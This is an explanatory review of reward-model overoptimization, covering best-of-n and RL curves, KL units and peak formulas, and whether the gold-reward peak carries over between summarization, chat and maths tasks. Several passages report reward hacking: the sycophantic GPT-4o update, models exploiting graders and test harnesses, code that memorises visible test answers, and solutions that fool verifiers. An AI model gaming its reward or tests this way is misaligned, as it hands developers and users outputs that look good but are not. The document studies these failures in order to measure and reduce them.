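# Whether the point where true reward peaks under proxy optimization carries over between tasks

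## What the gold reward peak is, and what it would mean for it to transfer

Overoptimization is the loss of real quality that results from optimizing a system too hard against an imperfect measure of that quality. The problem is older than language models, and economists know it as Goodhart's law, usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". It arises wherever the thing people want is hard to measure and a substitute is easy to measure. Developers of language models face it constantly because they rarely have a direct measure of a good answer and must train on substitutes.

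The *proxy reward* is the score that the optimization pushes up. The *gold reward* is the best available measure of what the developers want, and they use it only for checking. It might be human judgment, a larger scoring model, or an exact test of correctness. If a video site picks its recommendations by how often people click on them, for example, clicks are the proxy reward, and the gold reward might be whether viewers are glad a day later that they watched. Favouring clicks helps at first because it weeds out videos that interest nobody, but favouring them more strongly fills the site with click-bait. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) mentions this result in connection with YouTube's recommendations.

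One language-model example is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. According to *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on training language models, part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and this signal overpowered the main rewards during training. The updated model would validate nearly anything, including a user's feeling of being both a god and a prophet. OpenAI's benchmarks had looked good, but the company withdrew the update three days after release.

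The ratings influenced GPT-4o through a *learned reward model*, a second model that developers train on human comparisons, ratings or correctness labels to score new responses. Developers use it because they can't pay people to judge every response in a training run.

There are two common ways to optimize against such a score. In *best-of-n* sampling the model writes n responses to the same prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The model itself does not change, and a larger n means more optimization. *Reinforcement learning* does change the model. The training program samples responses, scores them, adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable, and repeats this for many steps. Developers often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the full reward for a response y to a prompt x is

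r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r is the proxy reward, π the model in training, π₀ the starting model, and β the strength of the penalty.

Both methods raise the proxy reward, more or less by construction. The gold reward often rises with it for a while, reaches a maximum and then falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this curve for learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The usual explanation is that high proxy scores mostly go with high quality among ordinary responses, but harder optimization reaches unusual responses, and more and more of those score well because of errors in the proxy.

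The *gold reward peak* is the point where gold reward is highest. Its *location* is the amount of optimization applied by that point, and its *height* is the gold reward reached there. Optimization past the peak is overoptimization, which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task, scored by the same measure. An overoptimized model can still score well on fresh examples by the proxy, because the fault is in the proxy itself.

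To stop while the proxy still tracks the goal, you have to know where the gold reward peaks. Stopping early misses possible gains in quality, and stopping late uses computation to make the model worse. The proxy reward can't show where the peak is, because it keeps rising both before and after it. Only gold labels can locate the peak, and they take a lot of work to collect. The training data alone took Stiennon and colleagues thousands of hours of labelers' time, for one kind of summary. It is therefore tempting to measure the peak once and reuse the number for the next task. General advice can encourage this too. Hugging Face's *Training FAQ* recommends keeping KL divergence, a measure of drift explained below, between 0 and 10 during reinforcement learning, without tying the range to a particular task. The stated purpose is to keep the text close to the starting model's, but a hurried reader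 could easily mistake 10 for a stopping point.

### Three claims about transfer

"The peak transfers" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

The weakest form of transfer is that a peak also exists on the new task, which isn't guaranteed. Gao and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, expected gold reward would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. Gold reward falls only if the proxy has some worse kind of error. It is also hard to show that no peak exists, because a curve that is still rising at n = 100 may peak at n = 1,000.

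A stronger claim is that the curve has the same shape, meaning that one formula fits both tasks with different coefficients. For illustration, if gold reward followed ax − bx², where x is the amount of optimization, it would peak at x = a/(2b). With a = 2 on both tasks, but b = 0.5 on one and b = 1 on the other, the peaks would lie at x = 2 and x = 1, so the stopping points would differ by a factor of two even though the formula is the same. A developer who knew the formula would still need some labels on the new task, but only enough to measure a few points, fit the coefficients and compute the peak.

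A developer could skip gold labels on the new task altogether if the peak came at the same amount of optimization as on the old task. The height of the peak could still differ, so stopping at that point could bring a large gain on one task and almost none on the other. Comparing amounts of optimization also requires choosing a unit.

### Units of optimization

The natural unit of optimization for best-of-n is n. It is exact, but it has no counterpart in reinforcement learning, and its effect depends on the task. Four samples will usually include a correct answer if the starting model solves half the problems in a set, but a hundred usually will not if it solves only one in a thousand.

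Training steps are easy to count but hard to compare between runs. A step with a large batch and a high learning rate can move a model much further than one with a small batch and a low rate, so the same peak can fall at different step counts in two runs that differ only in these settings. The proxy score is what training optimizes, but it is hard to compare between tasks. The scale of a learned reward model is arbitrary, and an 80 per cent pass rate on one set of tests has no fixed relation to 80 per cent on another.

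Most of the literature on reward models therefore uses *KL divergence* from the starting model:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

KL divergence is measured in *nats* when it is calculated with natural logarithms. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a way to picture the unit. If one keeps sampling from the starting model until a response falls in a chosen subset, the KL divergence from the starting model is minus the natural logarithm of the subset's probability. Three nats thus correspond to confining the model to a set that holds about 5 per cent of its ordinary responses, and ten nats to a set that holds about one in 22,000.

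KL is also an imperfect measure of optimization because, as OpenAI puts it, "not all nats are equal". A change unrelated to either reward, such as a new spelling convention, can increase KL without optimizing the proxy any further. A small, well-targeted change can alter a model's behaviour a great deal while adding very little KL. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare amounts of optimization between different methods. A small KL doesn't guarantee safety either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error grows, some models can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model.

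For best-of-n there is a standard formula, and its derivation is short. Rank the starting model's possible responses by proxy reward and let u be a response's percentile, from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the log ratio of new to old probability is log n + (n − 1) log u. Under the best-of-n distribution the average of log u is −1/n, which leaves

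KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Stiennon and colleagues treated this formula as exact, and many later papers did the same. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that it is only an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also lists it as a bound. The formula is nearly exact when each response is so improbable that n samples almost never repeat one, and when no two responses tie on proxy reward.

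Samples usually tie under a pass/fail score. Beirami and colleagues analyze a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. The true KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the formula's value grows without limit. The same reasoning applies to any pass/fail checker that breaks ties at random. Once one sample passes, drawing more changes nothing, and the KL never exceeds log(1/p), where p is the starting model's chance of passing. The last two columns below apply this to a single prompt.

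| n | Formula (nats) | True KL if half of responses pass | True KL if one in ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.69 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 5.0 | 0.69 | 2.3 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.69 | 2.3 |

Two pass/fail tasks that both peaked at n = 100 would therefore peak at the same KL according to the formula, but the true KL at one peak could be more than three times that at the other. Best-of-n suits only small amounts of optimization because going from 5 nats to 10 takes 150 times as many samples, as the first column of nats shows.

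KL figures from reinforcement learning runs are also easy to misread, because some papers give KL per response and others per token (the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step). The KL of a whole response is the expected sum of the KLs at its tokens (*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, 2025). Multiplying the average per-token figure by the average response length therefore gives the per-response figure. This is exact if the average runs over all tokens in the batch together, and approximate if it gives each response equal weight. Ten nats come to 0.2 nats per token over a 50-token summary, but 0.002 over a 5,000-token solution to a mathematics problem. The documentation of twinkle-kit, a training library, has a sample log with a KL of 0.003, apparently per token, which would mean 0.15 nats for that summary and 15 for that solution. A reader who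 compared the raw 0.003 with a published peak at 10 nats would conclude that the run was far short of 10 nats, even if its responses were long enough to put it past that point.

It helps to check which model the KL is measured from before converting it, because some logs record drift from a recent version of the model instead of the starting one. Whether KL is computed per token or per response also affects training when KL is used as a penalty. In the derivation in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), the per-response penalty penalizes each token for its own drift and the drift of the tokens after it, while the per-token penalty counts only the token's own drift.

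### Verifiers, accepted errors and hidden tests

On many tasks, a simple check can replace the learned score. A *verifier* is anything that judges whether a response is correct. A *program verifier* applies a rule or runs tests, for example by comparing a final number with an answer key, and a *learned verifier* is a model trained to judge correctness. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, uses the verifier's pass or fail as the reward. The model attempts a problem, typically several times, and training makes the attempts that passed more probable. Despite the name, this reward is still a proxy unless the verifier checks exactly what the developers want, and Lambert counts models' exploitation of graders and test harnesses as a present-day form of overoptimization.

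An *accepted error*, or false positive, is a wrong response that the verifier passes. An answer checker that searches the text for the right number will pass a response that lists ten candidates. A learned verifier may pass a fluent proof with a gap in it. The harm from a given error rate depends on how hard the task is. Suppose a verifier passes every correct response and 1 per cent of wrong ones. If the starting model is right half the time, about 99 in 100 passing responses are correct. If it is right once in a thousand attempts, accepted errors outnumber correct answers by ten to one, and training on passes would mostly reinforce mistakes. Gold reward may then *plateau*, levelling off below what an exact reward would reach, or *collapse*, falling during training. It peaks only if it rises before it collapses.

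*Hidden tests* are the usual gold reward for code. A programming task comes with visible tests, which determine the reward, and developers hold back other tests that don't affect it. If the visible tests for a sorting function use three particular lists, a program that only stores the three sorted answers will pass them all but fail on a fourth list. The gap between the pass rates on the visible and hidden tests measures how far the proxy has diverged from working code. But hidden tests can only catch the bugs they cover, and if they closely resemble the visible tests, both sets will miss the same bugs. A developer who keeps choosing the version of the model that does best on the hidden tests is also slowly starting to optimize against them.

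## Chat and summarization with learned reward models

Nobody can write a rule that decides whether a summary is good or a chat answer is helpful, so developers train models for these tasks against the score of a learned reward model. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues optimized summarization models against a reward model, letting them drift different distances from the starting model, and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually higher reward-model scores went with lower human ratings.

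To avoid the cost of human judgments, Gao and colleagues put a model in the raters' place, and later researchers have copied their design.

### A gold model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early work on making GPT-3 follow instructions, and treated its scores as the gold reward. They used a smaller language model to generate pairs of responses to InstructGPT's prompts, which cover a broad range of language tasks. The researchers used the gold model to label the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They could then optimize against a proxy and measure the gold score at any stage without asking people to rate the responses.

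They optimized using best-of-n, with n up to 60,000, and reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. They set the KL penalty to zero except in one group of experiments that varied it. Gold reward peaked under both methods.

These curves are averages over many prompts, and the curve for a single prompt can look quite different. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When samples were ranked by a proxy with 12 million parameters, the best of ten was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of a hundred was a description of a tornado. Its proxy score was much higher than the sponge's (0.90 against 0.23), but its gold score was −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a description of a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. So on this prompt, quality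 rose, fell and recovered. The smooth peak comes from averaging over the whole set of prompts, which is one reason to expect it to move when the set changes.

The proxies are trained on the gold model's labels and share its architecture, so the proxy and gold models may make more similar errors than a reward model and a person would. Gao and colleagues also point out that labels can differ from what people really want, for example when raters choose an answer that only looks right. Their set-up omits this second source of overoptimization, so the peak measured against the gold model may differ from the peak for human readers.

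### Formulas for the peak

KL behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues wrote their formulas in terms of its square root, d. If R is the gold reward gained over the starting model, they found

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. Roughly, a sets how fast quality rises at first, and b sets how much the proxy's errors reduce it later. The researchers attribute b mostly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

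The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and then found that it predicted the curve out to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They chose the formula for reinforcement learning after alternatives fitted or extrapolated less well. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

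The best-of-n formula is the earlier example ax − bx² with x = d. Its slope, a − 2bd, is zero at

d* = a/(2b)

which is a KL of a²/(4b²), and its height is a²/(4b). (A figure caption in the paper labels a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the location of the maximum.) For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, and setting it to zero gives

d* = exp(a/b − 1)

The KL there is exp(2a/b − 2), and the height is b times d*.

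The exponential makes the second peak very sensitive to the coefficients. The numbers in this table are illustrative, with a = 1 throughout.

| | KL at peak, b = 0.40 | KL at peak, b = 0.44 | Height, b = 0.40 | Height, b = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 1.6 nats | 1.3 nats | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Reinforcement learning | 20 nats | 13 nats | 1.79 | 1.57 |

Raising b by 10 per cent makes the reinforcement learning peak come more than a third earlier, but only an eighth lower. The shift in position grows as the reward model improves. With b = 0.25, the peak would lie at about 400 nats, and the same 10 per cent rise would move it to 195 nats. A good reward model lets you optimize for longer, but it also makes the stopping point harder to carry over, because a small difference in b between tasks moves the peak a long way.

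The formulas also give the effect of stopping at the wrong point. If a developer stops at c times the correct d, the share of the peak gain that remains is 2c − c² for best-of-n and c(1 − log c) for reinforcement learning, whatever a and b are.

| KL at the stop, relative to the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| One half | 91% | 95% |
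| Twice | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | a loss of about twice the peak gain | 0% |

In the first example, a developer who used the 20-nat peak on the task that peaks at 13 nats would lose about 3 per cent of the available gain. A peak taken from another task therefore does little harm if it is right to within a factor of two in KL, at least while these formulas hold. An error of a factor of four can eliminate the whole gain, and stopping too late is worse than stopping too early by the same factor.

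### What moved the peak, and what didn't

Gao and colleagues never changed the task in their main experiments. They changed everything else, and several of those changes moved the peak.

In reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* fitted all the proxies, and *b* fell smoothly as the reward models grew. The formula therefore predicts a peak at larger KL for larger reward models, and gold reward did peak substantially earlier with smaller ones. More training data raised gold reward and weakened the later decline, though *a* and *b* didn't follow a simple formula as the data grew. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models hardly did better than chance, and training on the same comparisons for more epochs didn't help.

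The peak's location also depended on the optimizer, with reinforcement learning needing far more KL than best-of-n both to reach its peak and to fall from it. Best-of-n searches close to the starting model, whereas the KL of a reinforcement learning run without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods look much more alike on a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, but reinforcement learning still has to raise the proxy further at first and then peaks at a higher gold reward.

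The size of the language model, on the other hand, barely changed where the peak fell. Gao and colleagues optimized models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger one started out better and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the larger model to exploit the reward model faster. The result is the best evidence in their paper that a peak can carry over from one situation to another, though it rests on only two model sizes.

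A KL penalty didn't improve the curve either. Gold reward depended only on the KL divergence the run had reached, so a stronger penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also consider what happens if developers collect fresh comparisons during training and renew the reward model k times at equal distances. If a and b stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the formula becomes

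R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

Setting its slope to zero puts the peak at k times the old d, and so at k² times the old KL. Two rounds instead of one would allow four times the KL. This prediction relies on simplifying assumptions that Gao and colleagues didn't test and expect to fail when the rounds become too short. Still, it shows that the stopping point can depend heavily on the number of rounds, which has nothing to do with the task.

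Another such decision is whether to combine several reward models. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) report that reward model ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that they also saw "visually similar results" on WebGPT, a question-answering system that uses a web browser. This suggests that the curve has a similar shape there, but they give no coefficients for WebGPT, so the footnote gives little evidence about whether the peak came at the same KL.

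### How far a given number of comparisons can take a model

The role of training data remained unclear. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias re-examined it in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a simple theory and much newer models.

Their theory treats the writing of a response as a choice from a large pool. The gold rewards of the responses in the pool are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a share p of them usable. The comparisons cover M pairs, chosen without knowledge of the prompt. The optimized model then chooses a usable response and may move at most K nats from the starting model. Its average gain can't exceed

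σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The minimum is there because two limits apply at once. The first comes from the KL budget. The starting model chooses without information about the rewards, so its expected reward is the average reward. Shifting K nats away from that model can raise the mean of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K).

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and about 2pM of those suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response. At best, then, the model picks the best of about 2pM known candidates, and the expected maximum of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m). (The 1 in the formula covers the option of falling back on an average response.)

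Suppose that 1 response in 100 suits a given prompt. With 600 comparisons, the data limit equals the KL limit at 2.6 nats, and the gain can't exceed 2.3σ. With 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, the two limits are equal at 8.7 nats, and the maximum gain is 4.2σ, which is less than double.

Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting the KL budget grow as log(pM), so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only another 0.7 nats. A smaller budget wastes some of the information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

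But the bound levels off at that point and never falls. In the part of the theory that shows the bound is nearly attainable, the proxy is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the comparisons. When the comparisons carry no information about a response, this proxy gives it an average score. Expected gold reward then equals expected proxy reward, so optimization can't raise one while lowering the other. Real reward models sometimes give high scores to strange responses. The theory therefore gives the KL at which gains run out, but finding where gold reward starts to fall would also require knowing how large the reward model's errors are on responses outside its data.

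The rule also depends on p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylized measure and do not estimate. If p were 1 in 10,000 on another task instead of 1 in 100, the recommended budget would drop by 4.6 nats for the same number of comparisons. Taken at face value, the rule therefore gives no reason to expect the same stopping point on all tasks.

The researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The prompts came from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. A fixed language model generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in pairs. Training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. To test the proxies, the researchers sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and measured the best-of-n curve up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats.

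They then fitted the highest gold reward on each curve to a straight line in √log M, which explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's true preference, the line explained around 95 per cent. The result also held when they replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights the sampled responses by proxy reward. For the smallest proxy, though, log M fitted about as well as its square root, so the exact form of the law is less certain than the high percentages suggest.

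All of these fits concern the height of the peak. Its location appears only in plots of whole curves for the smallest proxy, at four training set sizes with clean and noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues didn't fit the KL at the peak to log(pM), so the rule for the budget follows from the theory but hasn't been tested directly. They also swept only up to 8 nats, so they would have recorded any peak beyond that as a peak at 8.

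### Summarization without a separate reward model

True reward still peaks when there is no separate reward model. A *direct alignment algorithm* trains the language model itself on the comparisons, to favour the preferred response in each pair over the rejected one. The best-known example is direct preference optimization (DPO). A response's implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model. A smaller β lets the new model drift further from the starting model.

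In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three direct alignment algorithms on Reddit TL;DR, the dataset of forum posts and summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had used. DPO, IPO and SLiC apply different loss functions to the same comparisons. The researchers trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β. They measured gold reward by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

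Performance rose and then fell as KL increased under all three objectives, though not in every configuration. The 1B-parameter model drifted furthest and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9B model's performance declined less, with little or no decline under IPO.

This result can be reconciled with Gao and colleagues' finding that the size of the language model hardly matters, if what matters is the size of the reward model. Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed while they changed the language model. In a direct alignment algorithm, the same network serves as both, so making it larger also changes the implicit reward model.

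Rafailov and colleagues use a small example to show why quality can fall even when nobody optimizes a separate proxy. In the example, a prompt has three possible responses, and two raters have compared the first two and disagreed about which is better. DPO's loss is then lowest when the model gives those two responses equal probability. A model that gives each of them half the time achieves this, but so does a model that always gives the third response, which no rater has seen. Real comparisons also cover a tiny part of all possible responses, so training can shift probability to responses outside the data without increasing the loss.

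The usual training statistics didn't reveal the overoptimization. For a given model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs and how good the summaries were. Models also commonly inflate their scores by writing longer outputs. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and KL, but performance still declined at high KL.

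The reinforcement learning formula R = d(a − b log d) fitted these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula apart from a constant, fitted about equally well. The data confirm that d is a useful scale and that the curve bends downward, but they aren't enough to choose between the two formulas. The choice matters for computing the peak from a few early points, because the formulas respond very differently to a small change in b.

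Runs with wide KL budgets did best after about a quarter of the first pass through the data and got worse from there. This fraction shouldn't be used as a rule of thumb, because it depends on the size of the dataset and the learning rate. The researchers also saved only a few checkpoints, so the true peak could have come somewhat earlier or later.

Later work on the same dataset supports this. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3 billion parameters on TL;DR and judged it with a learned gold model. Under weak regularization, the existing methods that overoptimized peaked after 30 to 40 per cent of the data. The researchers' method weights each comparison by how probable its two responses are under the current model relative to the starting one, so comparisons count for less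 as the model drifts away from them. With this method, performance levelled off or kept improving where the older methods declined, at a much lower KL. Changing the loss function largely removed the peak over the two epochs of training, with the same task and comparisons.

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, returned to reinforcement learning on TL;DR. They replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs but doesn't keep the model close to the starting model. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, runs with the entropy bonus quickly overoptimized at all three model sizes. Runs with a KL penalty stayed stable in the same range of settings.

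Lower learning rates rescued the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters but not the one with 2.8 billion. This pattern doesn't fit a smooth trend with size, but each result comes from a single run, so it may be due to chance. Çağatan and Akgün also note that the largest model did well under the KL penalty while using very little KL, and conclude that the effective KL budget varies with model size.

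### Summaries and dialogue side by side

None of this isolates the effect of the task. An experiment that did would keep the language model, the gold model, the number of comparisons and the optimizer the same, change only the kind of prompt, and compare the KL at the two peaks.

Rafailov and colleagues repeated part of their study on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Performance again rose and then fell under both DPO and SLiC. But they also switched to a different language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, so a shift in the peak could come from the model as easily as from the task. The result is good evidence for their claim that overoptimization isn't peculiar to one model or dataset.

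Nguyen and colleagues come closer. They started from the same base model on TL;DR and Anthropic-HH, and plotted win rate against the square root of KL for each, fitting curves of the form Gao and colleagues proposed. The plots appear side by side, but the researchers use them to compare training methods and don't discuss whether the peaks line up. In their discussion, they report that their new method stops drifting at a square root of KL of about 5.5 (a KL of about 30 nats), which is easy to mistake for the peak.

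Çağatan and Akgün also wanted to include Anthropic-HH, but dropped it after failing to reproduce the published DPO results. A second implementation was unstable too, with DPO failing to beat the starting model and results varying widely between runs. This suggests why clean comparisons are hard to make, since noise large enough to hide whether training helps at all would also hide a modest shift in the peak.

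*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) provides a better comparison of the size of the gain. It uses the same 8-billion-parameter gold model for TL;DR and for a shortened version of AlpacaFarm, a set of chatbot instructions. It reports how often the gold model preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's reference response.

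| Language model | Task | Before reinforcement learning | After PPO | With their correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Summarization | 17.8% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | Chat | 12.5% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Summarization | 31.6% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Chat | 39.3% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

With PPO, the smaller model gained 45 percentage points on summarization and 9 on chat, while the other model gained 49 and 27. These gains were measured at the end of training, which may be before or after the peak, and most come from a single run. Still, differences this large make it unlikely that the height of the peak on one text task can be used to predict its height on another.

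The last column comes from retraining the reward model twice during the run on the original comparisons, with more weight on those that resemble the language model's current outputs. Ackermann and colleagues attribute overoptimization to the reward model becoming less accurate as those outputs move away from the reward model's training data. The retraining is meant to restore some of that accuracy without new labels.

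At each stage they also began to measure the KL penalty from the latest model instead of the original one, which lets the model drift further. In their own controls, a separate set of summarization runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from loosening the penalty. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, up to a point. The standard run had probably stopped before reaching its peak, which could not be seen from its final score alone.

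The location of the peak varies even within this family. Gao and colleagues moved it on one set of prompts by changing the reward model or the optimizer. On TL;DR the decline came early, late or not at all, depending on the loss function and the size of the model. Any KL value these papers report for the peak depends on the whole training set-up, so a developer who keeps the task but changes the reward model has less reason to trust it than one who only moves to a somewhat larger language model. The general shape has carried over much better, since true reward rose and then fell with instructions, summaries and dialogue, and with several generations of models.

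How far the task alone shifts the peak is still unknown, but the data to begin answering this may already exist. Aouad and colleagues used 128 test prompts, of which 43 concern coding and 14 concern mathematics. The same language model answered all of them, and the same proxies and gold model scored the answers. The published curves average over all 128 prompts. Separate curves for each topic would make it possible to compare peak locations across kinds of task with nearly everything else held fixed, though the curves would be noisy, especially the one for mathematics.

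## Choosing mathematics answers with a learned verifier

Unlike summaries, mathematics problems usually have an answer key, and comparing a final answer with the key gives an almost exact gold reward. But the key exists only for problems that somebody has already solved. A system that samples many solutions to a new problem needs another way to choose among them. A common method is to train a verifier on solved problems and return the solution it scores highest. The proxy is then a learned model, as in chat, but researchers can check the results against an answer key instead of using human raters or a gold reward model.

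In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built the standard version of this method and GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model of the same size to predict the label.

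Accuracy on new problems rose as the verifier ranked more solutions, up to 400 per problem, and then fell. The best-of-n formula puts 400 samples at 5.0 nats. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually does more harm than good because it turns up "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". An imperfect learned proxy can therefore produce a gold reward peak even when every answer is plainly right or wrong.

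The peak at 400 solutions is imprecise. The researchers used 100 solutions in most of their experiments because that already captured most of the benefit, so the curve must be fairly flat between 100 and 400. A small change in the verifier or the test problems could therefore move the peak a long way.

They also found they could use more samples by letting the highest-ranked solutions vote on the final answer, so that one badly misjudged solution couldn't win alone. With 100 samples, it was best to let the top 3 to 5 vote, and with 3,200 samples, about the top 30.

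### Why a larger sample can give a worse answer

A simplified calculation shows what determines where this kind of peak falls. Suppose that the language model solves a given problem with probability p on each attempt. With probability q it writes a wrong solution that the verifier scores above every correct one, and the verifier puts all other wrong solutions at the bottom. The best of n is then correct if the sample contains at least one correct solution and no high-scoring error. The probability of this is

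(1 − q)ⁿ − (1 − p − q)ⁿ

The main risk at small n is that no sample is correct, but at large n it becomes more important that the verifier may give a high score to at least one wrong answer.

| Correct solutions (p) | High-scoring errors (q) | Best n | Accuracy at best n | Accuracy at n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 24 | 97% | 67% |
| 20% | 1% | 14 | 83% | 2% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 151 | 82% | 67% |
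| 2% | 1% | 54 | 39% | 2% |

If high-scoring errors are equally common, the peak comes later on the harder problem, because finding a correct solution takes more attempts. If those errors become more common, the peak comes earlier and is lower. Real verifier scores overlap less neatly, so only the directions of these shifts matter. They still give a reason to expect the peak to move on a fixed set of problems, since a new language model changes p and usually q, and a new verifier changes q.

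### The same dataset with other models

Later work on GSM8K supports this. In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained their own version of the outcome verifier for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA2. They report that it did not choose effectively among more than 4 candidates (0.6 nats). Accuracy may have levelled off or fallen beyond that point, but either way the gains ended at a hundredth of the sample size that Cobbe and colleagues had found.

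They also trained a verifier with DPO, using correct solutions as the preferred responses and incorrect ones as the rejected responses. Its accuracy levelled off at about 16 candidates, or 1.8 nats. Both verifiers were trained on the same solutions, so changing the training method was enough to move the point where extra samples stopped helping. In a longer test, with up to 1,000 solutions per problem, the DPO verifier's lead over simple majority voting began to shrink slightly beyond 64 candidates.

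Hosseini and colleagues also improved the measurement itself. Repeatedly drawing k solutions and checking the winner gives noisy results, so they sampled N solutions once and averaged over every possible subset of size k. If the solutions are sorted by verifier score, and αᵢ is 1 when the solution in position i is correct and 0 otherwise, counting from zero, then

best-of-k accuracy = Σ C(N − i − 1, k − 1) αᵢ / C(N, k)

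where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. The top-ranked solution has a weight of k/N. With N = 128 and k = 64, as in their main comparison, half of each problem's result therefore depends on one solution. The estimate has no resampling noise, but it relies on fewer and fewer solutions towards the right-hand end of the curve, which is where a decline would appear.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 solutions per problem, or 8.2 nats, from Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The problems were 128 from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The researchers chose answers by majority vote, by the top score from an off-the-shelf reward model, ArmoRM, or by a vote weighted by ArmoRM's scores. All three methods improved at first and levelled off at around 100 samples, although the abstract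 gives the figure as several hundred.

For the smaller model on MATH, the share of problems with at least one correct solution (the *coverage*) rose from 82.9 per cent at 100 samples to 98.4 per cent at 10,000, but the share that the best selection method answered correctly rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent. Brown and colleagues also read 105 GSM8K solutions with correct final answers and judged the reasoning sound in over 90 per cent of them, so most were not lucky guesses that no verifier could be expected to recognize.

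They report a plateau and no decline. But with 128 problems, each one counts for 0.8 percentage points, so a shallow decline would be hard to see.

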